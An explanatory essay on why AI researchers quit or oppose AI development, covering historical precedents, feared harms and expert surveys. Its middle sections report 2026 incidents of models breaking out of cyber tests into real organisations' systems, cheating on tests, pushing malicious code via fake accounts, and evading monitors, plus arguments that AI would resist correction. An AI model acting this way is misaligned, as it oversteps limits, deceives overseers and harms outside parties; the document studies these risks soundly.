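# Why researchers withdraw from or oppose AI development: motives and anticipated risks

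## Forms of withdrawal and opposition, and their precedents in science

Some people who build or study artificial intelligence (AI) quit their jobs, turn down certain projects or campaign against further development because they expect the technology to do serious harm. Many of them could keep earning high salaries in the field, and some colleagues who share their fears keep working in it. The decision depends largely on which harm a person expects and whether they believe leaving would make it less likely.

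Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general AI models. Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause serious harm, and much of it concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The two kinds of research overlap in practice, since a model that follows instructions more faithfully is also a better product. The most extreme fears concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

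### Four ways to act

The simplest form of withdrawal is to resign. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, saying that AI labs were gambling with people's lives, and that the company's alignment science lead replied that Coxon was correct.

A researcher can also refuse one kind of work and carry on with the rest. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes a boycott of this sort from April 2018. Fifty signatories pledged to end all collaboration with KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, because they feared one of its centres was working with the arms company Hanwha Systems on autonomous weapons, which select and kill targets by themselves. KAIST soon said it would not work on such weapons.

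Employees can protest and keep their jobs, as some 3,000 people at Google did that same month when they signed an open letter against Project Maven, a US Department of Defense AI project. People can also campaign from outside companies. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in early 2013 and includes many AI researchers, seeks an international ban on autonomous weapons. By the end of that year, the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty forum for arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, had agreed to take up the subject. Some 4,500 AI and robotics researchers later signed a July 2015 open letter about these weapons. Belfield credited researchers with a key part in getting the issue onto the agenda, though the campaign had not won a ban by 2020.

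Withdrawal means leaving an AI job, project or research area, or declining to enter one, because of expected harm. Refusal is narrower, because the person turns down only a particular kind of AI work and may continue with other kinds. Opposition is public effort, from inside or outside AI companies, to slow, limit or stop AI development. One person often does several of these in turn.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

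The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for such choices in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Members who think their organisation is getting worse can leave (exit) or try to change it by complaining, arguing and organising (voice). Loyalty is an attachment to the organisation that makes people delay leaving, which gives voice more time to work.

Hirschman therefore expected that people with good alternatives and little hope of being heard would tend to leave, while people who feel attached to the organisation and think they have some influence over it would tend to protest first. Managers have more reason to listen to complaints from employees who could leave, but when leaving is too easy, the people who care most may go early, and the organisation loses its sharpest critics.

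AI researchers have found it unusually easy to leave their employers. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of DeepMind, said in 2019 that "the best thing AI researchers can do is vote with their feet". He reasoned that researchers were scarce, so each one had a lot of power. Hirschman's argument gives some reason to doubt this advice. A departure puts pressure on managers only if they notice it, know the reason and struggle to fill the post, and the colleagues who stay have lost an ally.

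Hirschman also considered harms that a person cannot escape by leaving. A customer who dislikes a brand of soap can buy another, but an engineer who resigns from a weapons laboratory still lives in a world with the weapon. Hirschman argued that the real choice in such cases is between protesting from inside and from outside. If that is right, people who leave AI companies because they fear a catastrophe should keep talking about it afterwards, while people who mainly want to avoid taking part in something wrong may leave quietly. The theory offers no way to measure how much influence a worried employee has, and two people with the same fears can judge that differently.

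### What earlier scientists objected to

Scientists in other fields faced the same decision long before modern AI. In the best-known cases, they objected to the purpose of the work, to a danger in it or, in one case, to a technical claim they thought false.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he dated his doubts to March 1944, when General Leslie Groves remarked over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Talks with Niels Bohr, who foresaw a nuclear arms race between East and West, added to his doubts. When it became evident in late 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat's reason for joining no longer applied, and he asked to leave.

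*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once Germany's failure was clear. Rotblat wondered why others stayed, since fear of Germany had been the main motive for many of them. The reason he heard most often was curiosity. Physicists wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and meant to debate the use of the bomb only after the test. Others believed that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Some agreed that the project should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat considered all of these people a minority with a social conscience, and thought the majority were content to let others decide how to use their work. He wrote this some forty years later, partly from conversations long after the event, so his ranking of the motives is a personal impression.

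Rotblat also had to keep his reasons for leaving secret. Security officers had compiled a dossier accusing him of being a spy who planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that the conversations reported in it were invented. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. They agreed he would say he was worried about his wife in Poland, so colleagues who might have shared his reasoning did not hear it at the time. Once in Britain, he moved into medical physics and spent decades campaigning, notably through the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discuss the nuclear threat. This is what Hirschman's argument would suggest for someone who cannot escape the harm by leaving.

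Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also objected to the purpose of a project, but he did not work on it, so he refused to help instead of resigning. He had developed a prototype automatic anti-aircraft gun during the Second World War, according to *Speaking Out against Socially Destructive Technologies*. After the war, a researcher at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of a wartime paper to help with a guided missile project. Wiener published his refusal as an open letter, *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that giving out scientific information is not necessarily an innocent act. He argued that guided missiles could serve only to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately, and that a scientist who helped make them would give unlimited power to the people Wiener least trusted with it.

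Wiener knew that the company could get the paper elsewhere, and called his protest a matter of form. He hoped to influence other scientists, so he sent the letter to the press to let them decide for themselves how to respond to similar requests. He added that he did not expect to publish any future work that might do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists". This is in some tension with the same letter's attack on military secrecy as a threat to science. His answer was that he would not accept censorship in which he had no part.

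The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA in the 1970s expected great benefits from it but worried about an accident. Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different organisms. Researchers were copying the new molecules inside *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to elements that copy themselves. The eleven signers acknowledged that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay might prevent some worthwhile experiments.

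Many scientists protested, yet all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists also attending, to decide whether to end the pause. They concluded, though not unanimously, that most of the work should go ahead behind physical and biological barriers, with stricter barriers for riskier experiments. One biological barrier was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) lists a few experiments that still had to wait, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous microbes and of genes for toxins.

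The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in July 1976, and within a few years experience showed that the dangers were minimal. Supporters of a pause in AI development can cite Asilomar as proof that scientists are able to stop, while people who reject the fears can cite it as a case of scientists worrying over very little. Both readings are fair, but the NIH paid for the vast majority of the research and could withhold money from anyone who ignored the rules, whereas no public funder has that power over frontier AI companies.

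The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a missile defense advisory panel in 1985 because he believed that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the system's software. In May, the office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, had invited him onto the panel, which advised on computing and paid $1,000 a day (Parnas 1988, *SDI*). He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays with his letter. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas 1985) stresses that he had no objection to weapons development in general and had worked on military software for years.

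The argument starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. In an analogue device, a small change in the input produces a small change in the output, so engineers can use mathematics and a limited number of tests to rule out surprises within the device's normal range. A large program has an enormous number of separate states, with little repetition among them. It can work in one state and fail in the next, and nobody can test them all. Ordinary software becomes dependable because people use it, find the faults and repair them. Missile-defence software would get no realistic trial before the war in which it had to work. It would face targets and decoys with unknown characteristics, and the battle would end before anyone could correct a mistake.

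Other experts thought that he had given up too soon. The Los Angeles Times' *Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel* reported the reply that the panel existed to explore such problems and try to solve them. The panel was more hopeful about the software in its own report, the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986). The United States never built the full system, so neither view was tested in practice.

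In a magazine interview two years later, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors*, Parnas (1987) went beyond technical objections. He called the development of the system dangerous because it would provoke countermeasures and more nuclear weapons, and he wanted no more contracts from the US military. He also recalled scientists who admitted to him that the shield Reagan had described was not real but said the programme was good for their laboratories. A resignation letter is good evidence of what a person was willing to put on record at the time, but it may not show everything that person thought then or came to think later.

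The kind of objection matters because it determines what could answer it. Safer handling of the bomb would not have answered Rotblat's objection, which was to the bomb's purpose. The biologists' worry faded as they gained experience with the organisms. Parnas would have needed a convincing way to establish that the software worked before anyone relied on it. AI researchers raise objections of all these kinds. The KAIST boycott was about a purpose, while the fear that an AI system will escape human control is about a danger. Someone who thinks that an employer's safety plan cannot work has an objection much like Parnas's.

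### How AI researchers came to act as a group

Rotblat and Parnas each left on their own, but AI researchers have often acted in large numbers. Belfield tried to explain how this collective action arose between 2013 and 2019. Part of the explanation is a shared culture. Political scientists call a network of recognised experts an "epistemic community" when its members share beliefs about how their subject works, standards of evidence and a policy aim. The nuclear scientists and strategists behind the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty are an example. AI researchers went to the same few conferences and posted their papers on the same free websites. A January 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico led to an open letter for safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. A 2017 conference, again at Asilomar, produced a set of principles that several thousand researchers signed.

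Employees' bargaining power explains the rest. Specialists with little or no industry experience could make between $300,000 and $500,000 a year in salary and stock, which suggests they were hard to replace, and companies that sell to the public have to worry about bad publicity. Belfield suggested that managers and the US government seem to have thought they could settle military AI between themselves, and were unprepared to need employees' agreement too. Low union membership weakened the employees' position, as did non-disclosure agreements, which limited what they could say in public even after leaving.

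Belfield also cited a survey of British technology workers in which 16% of those in AI had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of all technology workers. The survey was small, and respondents could interpret "harm" in their own way, so it is better evidence of AI workers' willingness to leave than of fear of any particular outcome.

The study is also limited because Belfield picked the cases as illustrations, and most of them are successes. Belfield only briefly mentions employees' letters against work for US immigration agencies, which had no such clear result. Belfield did see reasons the successes might not continue. Universities were training many more AI specialists, which could weaken each one's bargaining position unless demand grew as fast, and newcomers who had not spent years at the same small conferences might be less willing to act together.

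## The harms researchers expect and how each would come about

Most of the protests that Belfield studied concerned weapons, whose harm needs little explanation. Many researchers who leave AI companies now fear harms that have not happened yet, so they have to explain how those harms would come about. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort possible harms by their cause: people who use AI to do harm, AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, or the combined effect of many systems spread through society, for which nobody in particular is responsible. They expect most real cases to involve more than one of these causes.

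They also sort harms by severity. They call a disaster a catastrophe if it affects around a tenth of the world's population but the survivors can rebuild. In an existential disaster, humanity permanently loses its potential, either because everyone is dead or because people can never regain the power to change course. Engineers usually make a technology safer by learning from accidents, but this fails if the first accident is existential.

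Each of these feared harms depends on a chain of events, and the whole chain is less likely than any one of its steps. If a chain has four steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is about 6%. A sceptic therefore only needs to show that one step won't happen. But several chains may lead to the same disaster, so anyone who counts only one will underestimate the risk.

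### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a full account of how this could happen. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

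The researchers' account begins with how developers make modern AI models. An automated training process adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model does well on the training tasks, so engineers do not write its behaviour line by line. Nobody can reliably identify a model's goals from its weights or set a goal by editing them by hand. Training also rewards what developers can measure, which may differ from what they want. A model can learn to exploit the difference, for example by passing a test without doing the work the test was meant to check.

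The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, gave a model a cybersecurity test that a set-up mistake had made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own test systems, but it did no damage.

The next step is resistance to correction. A system that pursues almost any goal will achieve less of it if people switch the system off or change the goal. If the system is capable enough to foresee this, it has a reason to prevent the correction, even without malice or a wish to live. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published a well-known version of this argument in 2012. One way to avoid correction is to behave well until people can no longer intervene, so good behaviour in a test would be weak evidence of good goals. Scher and colleagues think such a system could cause human extinction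 deliberately, for instance to stop people from building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals incompatible with human survival.

Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors, would leave people less time to notice any of this. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce AI far beyond human ability within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median dates for the automation of AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Parnas had a similar worry about correcting missile-defence software in time.

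When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). He expected superhuman systems that could hack anything and "acquire real power and resources".

Few people in the field now deny that training produces some behaviour nobody wanted. The main dispute is whether bad behaviour on a particular task could develop into a lasting goal that a system would defend against its developers.

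### The test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had entered the real computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, testers typically instruct a model to break into a simulated network to find out what it could do if someone misused it. They usually switch off the safeguards that come with the public product.

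On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published by Anthropic on 30 July, reports that this disclosure prompted the company to search its own records, where it found three cases in which a model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation.

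A fourth case emerged in August. By then Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed some relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, the model had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the real internet. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, concluded that the cause was not a model deciding to break out.

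That is fair about the connection, but it does not explain what the models did once they were connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and an internal research model attacked outside systems, as Stan reported. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

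Google's case looks milder. Its Gemini model got into the systems of three companies during a test in May, and a Google executive said the model stopped each time it identified the company as real, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026).

AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given the model, Claude Mythos 5, internet access, so an accidental connection cannot explain this one. The model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it tried to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

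These incidents are good evidence for the first step of the chain, because models at more than one company pursued a task past limits that people had meant them to respect. They are much weaker evidence for the disputed step, because the models were pursuing a goal that their testers had given them, and none of these accounts describes a model defending a goal of its own against its developers. Someone who expects loss of control can answer that a system without its own goals is still dangerous if it treats people's restrictions as obstacles to its task, and that a more capable system would get past more of those restrictions.

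The fourth Anthropic case went unnoticed for about seven months. It took place in January and the company discovered it in August, although it had the transcripts all along.

### Whether people could tell

XenoSpectrum reported that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when Anthropic and AISI examined them, but that the two organisations disagreed about why. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could the models' ability to recognise a test. The reason matters because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test may behave badly elsewhere.

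AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) calls what is at stake monitorability, the degree to which people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In practice, a second AI model often does the monitoring by reading the first model's actions, its chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before acting), or both.

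AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to map how oversight might get worse. The institute followed it in December with measurements in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), which found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

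One of these properties is that a model has to write out its reasoning to solve a hard problem. Without writing out its working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the tested models was about 6 minutes. These figures appear in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an account of the report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Recent models were also more reliable at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

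AISI also told models to escape simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, nearly half of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The comparison is limited because it excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, almost two-thirds of the total, and because the model was a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly every attempt that required the most complex actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

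These results measure what models can do when instructed, so they are weak evidence of what models are inclined to do, and AISI gave no figure for how often models hide their reasoning in ordinary use. The trend is still worrying because it seems to come from the same improvements that make models more useful. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better basic training to more reasoning without written steps. Its researchers used imperfect measures, but they expect the company's models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

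*AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) raised the possibility that the newest systems could become safer and harder to monitor at the same time. Developers would then have to rely more on their training methods while losing one of the main ways to check whether those methods had worked. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) calls oversight increasingly critical because alignment remains unsolved. After the summer's incidents, the companies moved quickly to close off their test environments, but *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argued that the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with models' capabilities.

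### How fast it could happen

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are among the best-known critics of the idea that superintelligence will suddenly remake the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast it affects society will depend on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, where they objected to both hopeful and fearful accounts that treat it almost as a separate species.

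Medicine is their main example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so cures would lag behind the discoveries. They complain that the heads of AI companies ignore such obstacles, and that some of the industry's strongest critics do too when they assume that superintelligence would overcome them all.

They also question automated AI research, the step that would make loss of control happen quickly. Most tests of it use tasks where success is easy to verify, and AI has improved rapidly on those. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended work. When they had frontier AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If the gap persists, automated research could stall at the parts that depend on judgement, such as deciding which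 question is worth asking.

The argument about obstacles is strong for hospitals, courts and most employers, but much weaker inside a frontier AI company, which can use its own models for its own research without waiting for a regulator or for customers to change their habits. The summer's incidents happened in tests, before slow adoption could have had any effect. Kapoor and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they treat automated AI research as a separate question and plan to keep testing for it.

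Their finding about research papers is more relevant, but it may not settle much. Computers can check the results of much AI research, such as whether a new training method reduces errors or a program runs faster. AI systems could speed up that part considerably while still writing poor papers. Developers already use them to accelerate AI research, as AISI notes in its primer. The rejected papers also show only what agents could do at the time of the test. Because the field is moving fast, Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat it with improved models.

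The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to an earlier step in the argument, denying that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and produce text have little in common, and Bender regards the shared label as marketing that goes back to a 1955 grant proposal. On this view, nobody can extrapolate from better chatbots to superintelligence, because no single thing is advancing from one to the other. This is a useful warning against loose talk of what "AI" will do next, but the loss-of-control argument depends only on particular systems pursuing goals with increasing skill, whatever they are called. Several such systems got into real companies' networks in 2026.

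### Misuse

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with AI. In the usual scenario, someone wants to do great damage but lacks the skill. A model's safeguards fail and it supplies the missing expertise, the person carries out the plan, and the victims' defences are inadequate. Grey and Segerie stress that one motivated person with AI might do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

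The evidence that models have the expertise is fairly strong. AISI tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years and published the trends in December 2025. The systems had improved rapidly at attacking and defending computers, and far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025).

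Safeguards had improved too. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. They still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. Several hours of expert work would put off a casual user, but probably not a determined group. Safeguards also help only while the developer controls the model, because people who download its weights can retrain it to ignore them.

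For cyberattacks, the rest of the chain is already largely in place, because the attack happens entirely in software. *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Google has found criminal AI agents breaking into systems without human help. The summer's test incidents are better evidence for this harm than for loss of control, because they show that models without safeguards can get into real networks, however one interprets their goals. The balance between attack and defence remains in dispute, since a model that finds weaknesses for a criminal can also find them for the people who repair them.

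For biological weapons, the most disputed step is turning knowledge into a working weapon, which takes materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill. A model that beats experts on written questions may still be unable to guide a novice through the physical work. People who take this risk seriously reply that the number of successful attacks need not rise much for the harm to be severe, because one engineered epidemic could kill millions and nobody can recall a pathogen once it has spread.

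Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they put less faith in keeping them from dangerous people and more in resilience, meaning a society's ability to withstand attacks. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. For misuse, it might mean repairing software faster and detecting outbreaks earlier. Scher and colleagues agree that humanity could probably survive even an unprecedented catastrophe caused by misuse, which is why they consider loss of control uniquely serious.

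### Concentration of power

Rulers and companies have always depended on other people's cooperation. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay orders, and engineers can protest, as Google's employees did over Project Maven. If AI systems could do the work of these people, such resistance would matter much less. A small group that controlled the best systems could then use them for surveillance, propaganda and policing, and become very hard to remove. Grey and Segerie count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential disaster, even if the population survived.

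This story is weakest in assuming that one company or state could get far enough ahead of the others and stay there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused AI development alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A lead that short makes a lasting monopoly look unlikely. But automated AI research could make even a short lead decisive, because the leader's AI systems would speed up its own progress. The fear of a monopoly therefore depends on the same disputed feedback loop as the fear of losing control of AI.

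A government does not need to lead the world in AI to control its own population with it. It only has to be well ahead of its citizens, and most governments with a large police force and access to good models could be. This danger seems more plausible than one that depends on leading the world, and Wiener's refusal rested on a similar worry.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Some researchers expect people to lose influence over their societies even if every AI system works as designed and nobody seizes power. A company hands a task to an AI system because it is cheaper, and its competitors have to do the same or lose business. The employees who used to do the task get out of practice, and after some years they can no longer judge whether the system does it well. Grey and Segerie call this growing dependence enfeeblement.

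As more offices, ministries and newsrooms delegate work to AI, workers lose the bargaining power that came from being needed. A state that relied on AI for most of its income and administration would have less reason to listen to them. Each decision to delegate may be sensible and easy to reverse at the time, but reversing them all could be nearly impossible once few people remember how to do the work.

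The dispute is over whether societies would let this go so far. Kapoor and colleagues' argument is strongest here, because the whole process would have to happen through organisations they describe as slow. Regulation, professional norms, inertia and political resistance all limit how quickly anyone can hand decisions to a machine. Kapoor and colleagues also regard institutions as an important source of stability.

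Slowness, however, only partly answers a fear about a gradual process. Kapoor and colleagues also want institutions to change. They ask how to make drug testing faster, for instance, and criticise people who defend existing arrangements for their own sake. Some of the friction that protects human control also delays medicines. Reformers would have to reduce those delays without losing the protection, and nobody has shown how to tell in advance which friction can safely be removed.

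This is also the hardest of the fears to test. No single event would show that people had begun to lose influence in this way, whereas a model that breaks into a company's network leaves a record. Two observers could watch the same ministry adopt AI and disagree about whether anything had gone wrong.

### Harms already present

Existing AI systems can already cause disinformation, surveillance, bias and job loss. Grey and Segerie cite a public database of more than 1,000 cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. They mention unfair decisions in hiring and lending, leaks of private information, a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering, and the use of AI in American prisons to monitor inmates' calls.

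These harms would come about in a few steps. When a lender trains a system on past decisions, the system learns any unfairness in them, and rejected applicants cannot find out why they were turned down. Prison staff could once listen to only a sample of calls, but software can go through all of them. Convincing fakes cost almost nothing to make, and they also make people trust genuine recordings less.

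People disagree more about how much AI contributes to these harms than about whether they happen. The existence of a fake video does not prove that it changed anyone's mind. Employers cut jobs because of interest rates and weak sales as well as new software, so AI's effect on unemployment is particularly hard to isolate. The number of reported incidents rises when more people use AI or more journalists write about it, even if each use is no more harmful than before.

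Researchers also disagree about which harms to prioritize. Some want to work to prevent an existential disaster even if they consider it unlikely, because it would be irreversible. Critics focused on present harms can point out that people are already being harmed, and that attention to superintelligence does not help them.

### What each harm argues for

Harm from using AI is a reason to limit its use, while harm from building a system at all is a reason not to build it.

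Loss of control is the clearest case of a harm that comes from building AI. A dangerous system could act before anyone sold it, as the internal research model in one of Anthropic's four incidents did, so rules for customers would come too late. Scher and colleagues therefore want to ban training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the ban would cover kinds of systems that already exist. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

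They would also restrict research that made smaller training runs more powerful, and they would let people keep using today's AI. The halt would have to apply in every country. They accept that it would cost industry a great deal and delay real benefits. The halt is reasonable to someone who accepts every step of the argument, but very hard to justify for someone who rejects the step about resistance to correction or the one about automated research.

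The harm a researcher fears also affects which work they can accept. Researchers who believe that building superintelligence is itself the danger contribute to it through their ordinary work on better models, so turning down military contracts does not solve the problem. They have reason to leave capabilities research unless they accept the race argument, that careful developers should keep building because less careful rivals will build anyway. Someone who objects to police surveillance can refuse that project and work on translation software with a clear conscience. An employer can also satisfy such an objection, as KAIST did after the boycott.

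The options for limiting misuse depend on who controls the model. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can check customers, watch for suspicious requests and improve its safeguards. It can do none of this reliably once the weights are public, so the alternatives are to decide beforehand not to release them, to avoid training models with the most dangerous skills, or to strengthen society's defences.

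Fear of concentrated power is a reason to limit what governments and companies may do with AI, but it can also be a reason to oppose a halt. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement with the United States and China as the first members of its governing council. They admit that the agreement would open some routes to authoritarian rule, though they think it would open fewer than the present course. Someone who mainly fears a government that can't be removed may not want to give two governments that much control over computing. The fear that people will gradually lose influence mostly supports rules about which decisions must stay with people, since there is no single dangerous system to ban. A halt would also slow that loss, and Scher and colleagues hope for support from people who don't particularly fear AI takeover.

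Some critics of present harms want more than limits on use. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) call recognising the harms while still making room for responsible use an untenable middle ground. They locate the problems in the systems at large, the companies behind them and the governments those companies increasingly influence, so better behaviour by individual users would not solve them. They can therefore oppose building these systems as firmly as people who fear extinction do, without believing that superintelligence is coming.

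## What surveys and interviews show about researchers' fears

Researchers disagree about which of these harms to expect, and surveys give a rough idea of how many hold each view. Two of the largest surveys seem to contradict each other. In one, from October 2023, half of respondents put the chance of AI causing human extinction, or something similarly bad, at 5% or more. In the other, from the summer of 2024, only about 3% of respondents named that kind of disaster as their greatest worry about AI.

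### The chance of a catastrophe

Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reports one of the early polls of AI experts. The experts saw about a one-in-three chance that high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. "Bad" could cover anything from mass unemployment to extinction, so the answer is hard to connect to any particular harm.

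AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of surveys on the subject. It surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, with 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that in both years the median respondent gave a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Another team had asked a similar question and found 2%.

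Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported the third survey, which AI Impacts ran in October 2023 with 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts kept nearly all the earlier questions so that it could compare the answers (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). One question was how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Disempowerment here means that people survive but lose control of their future.

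The 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which adapted the same question. Half of the respondents gave 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged between 27% and 32% to bring the mean up to 16.2%. The much-quoted 5% therefore comes from a field in which many people think the danger is small and many others think it is very large.

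AI Impacts gave different versions of the question to different people. According to its *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% for every version except one, where it was 10%. That version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI. This can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general, because it is one of the ways those could happen. Naming a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference is small compared with the disagreement among respondents, but it is a good reason not to treat 5% as precise.

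Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the published account of the survey, gives a combined forecast of a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines will outperform humans at every possible task. That was 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. When AI Impacts asked instead about the full automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 69 years later, in 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

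Many respondents had both strong hopes and strong fears. About 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes. Depending on how AI Impacts worded the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

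The survey also covered less permanent harms. AI Impacts presented eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved. More than half of respondents thought several deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern, including the spread of false information, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and worsening inequality.

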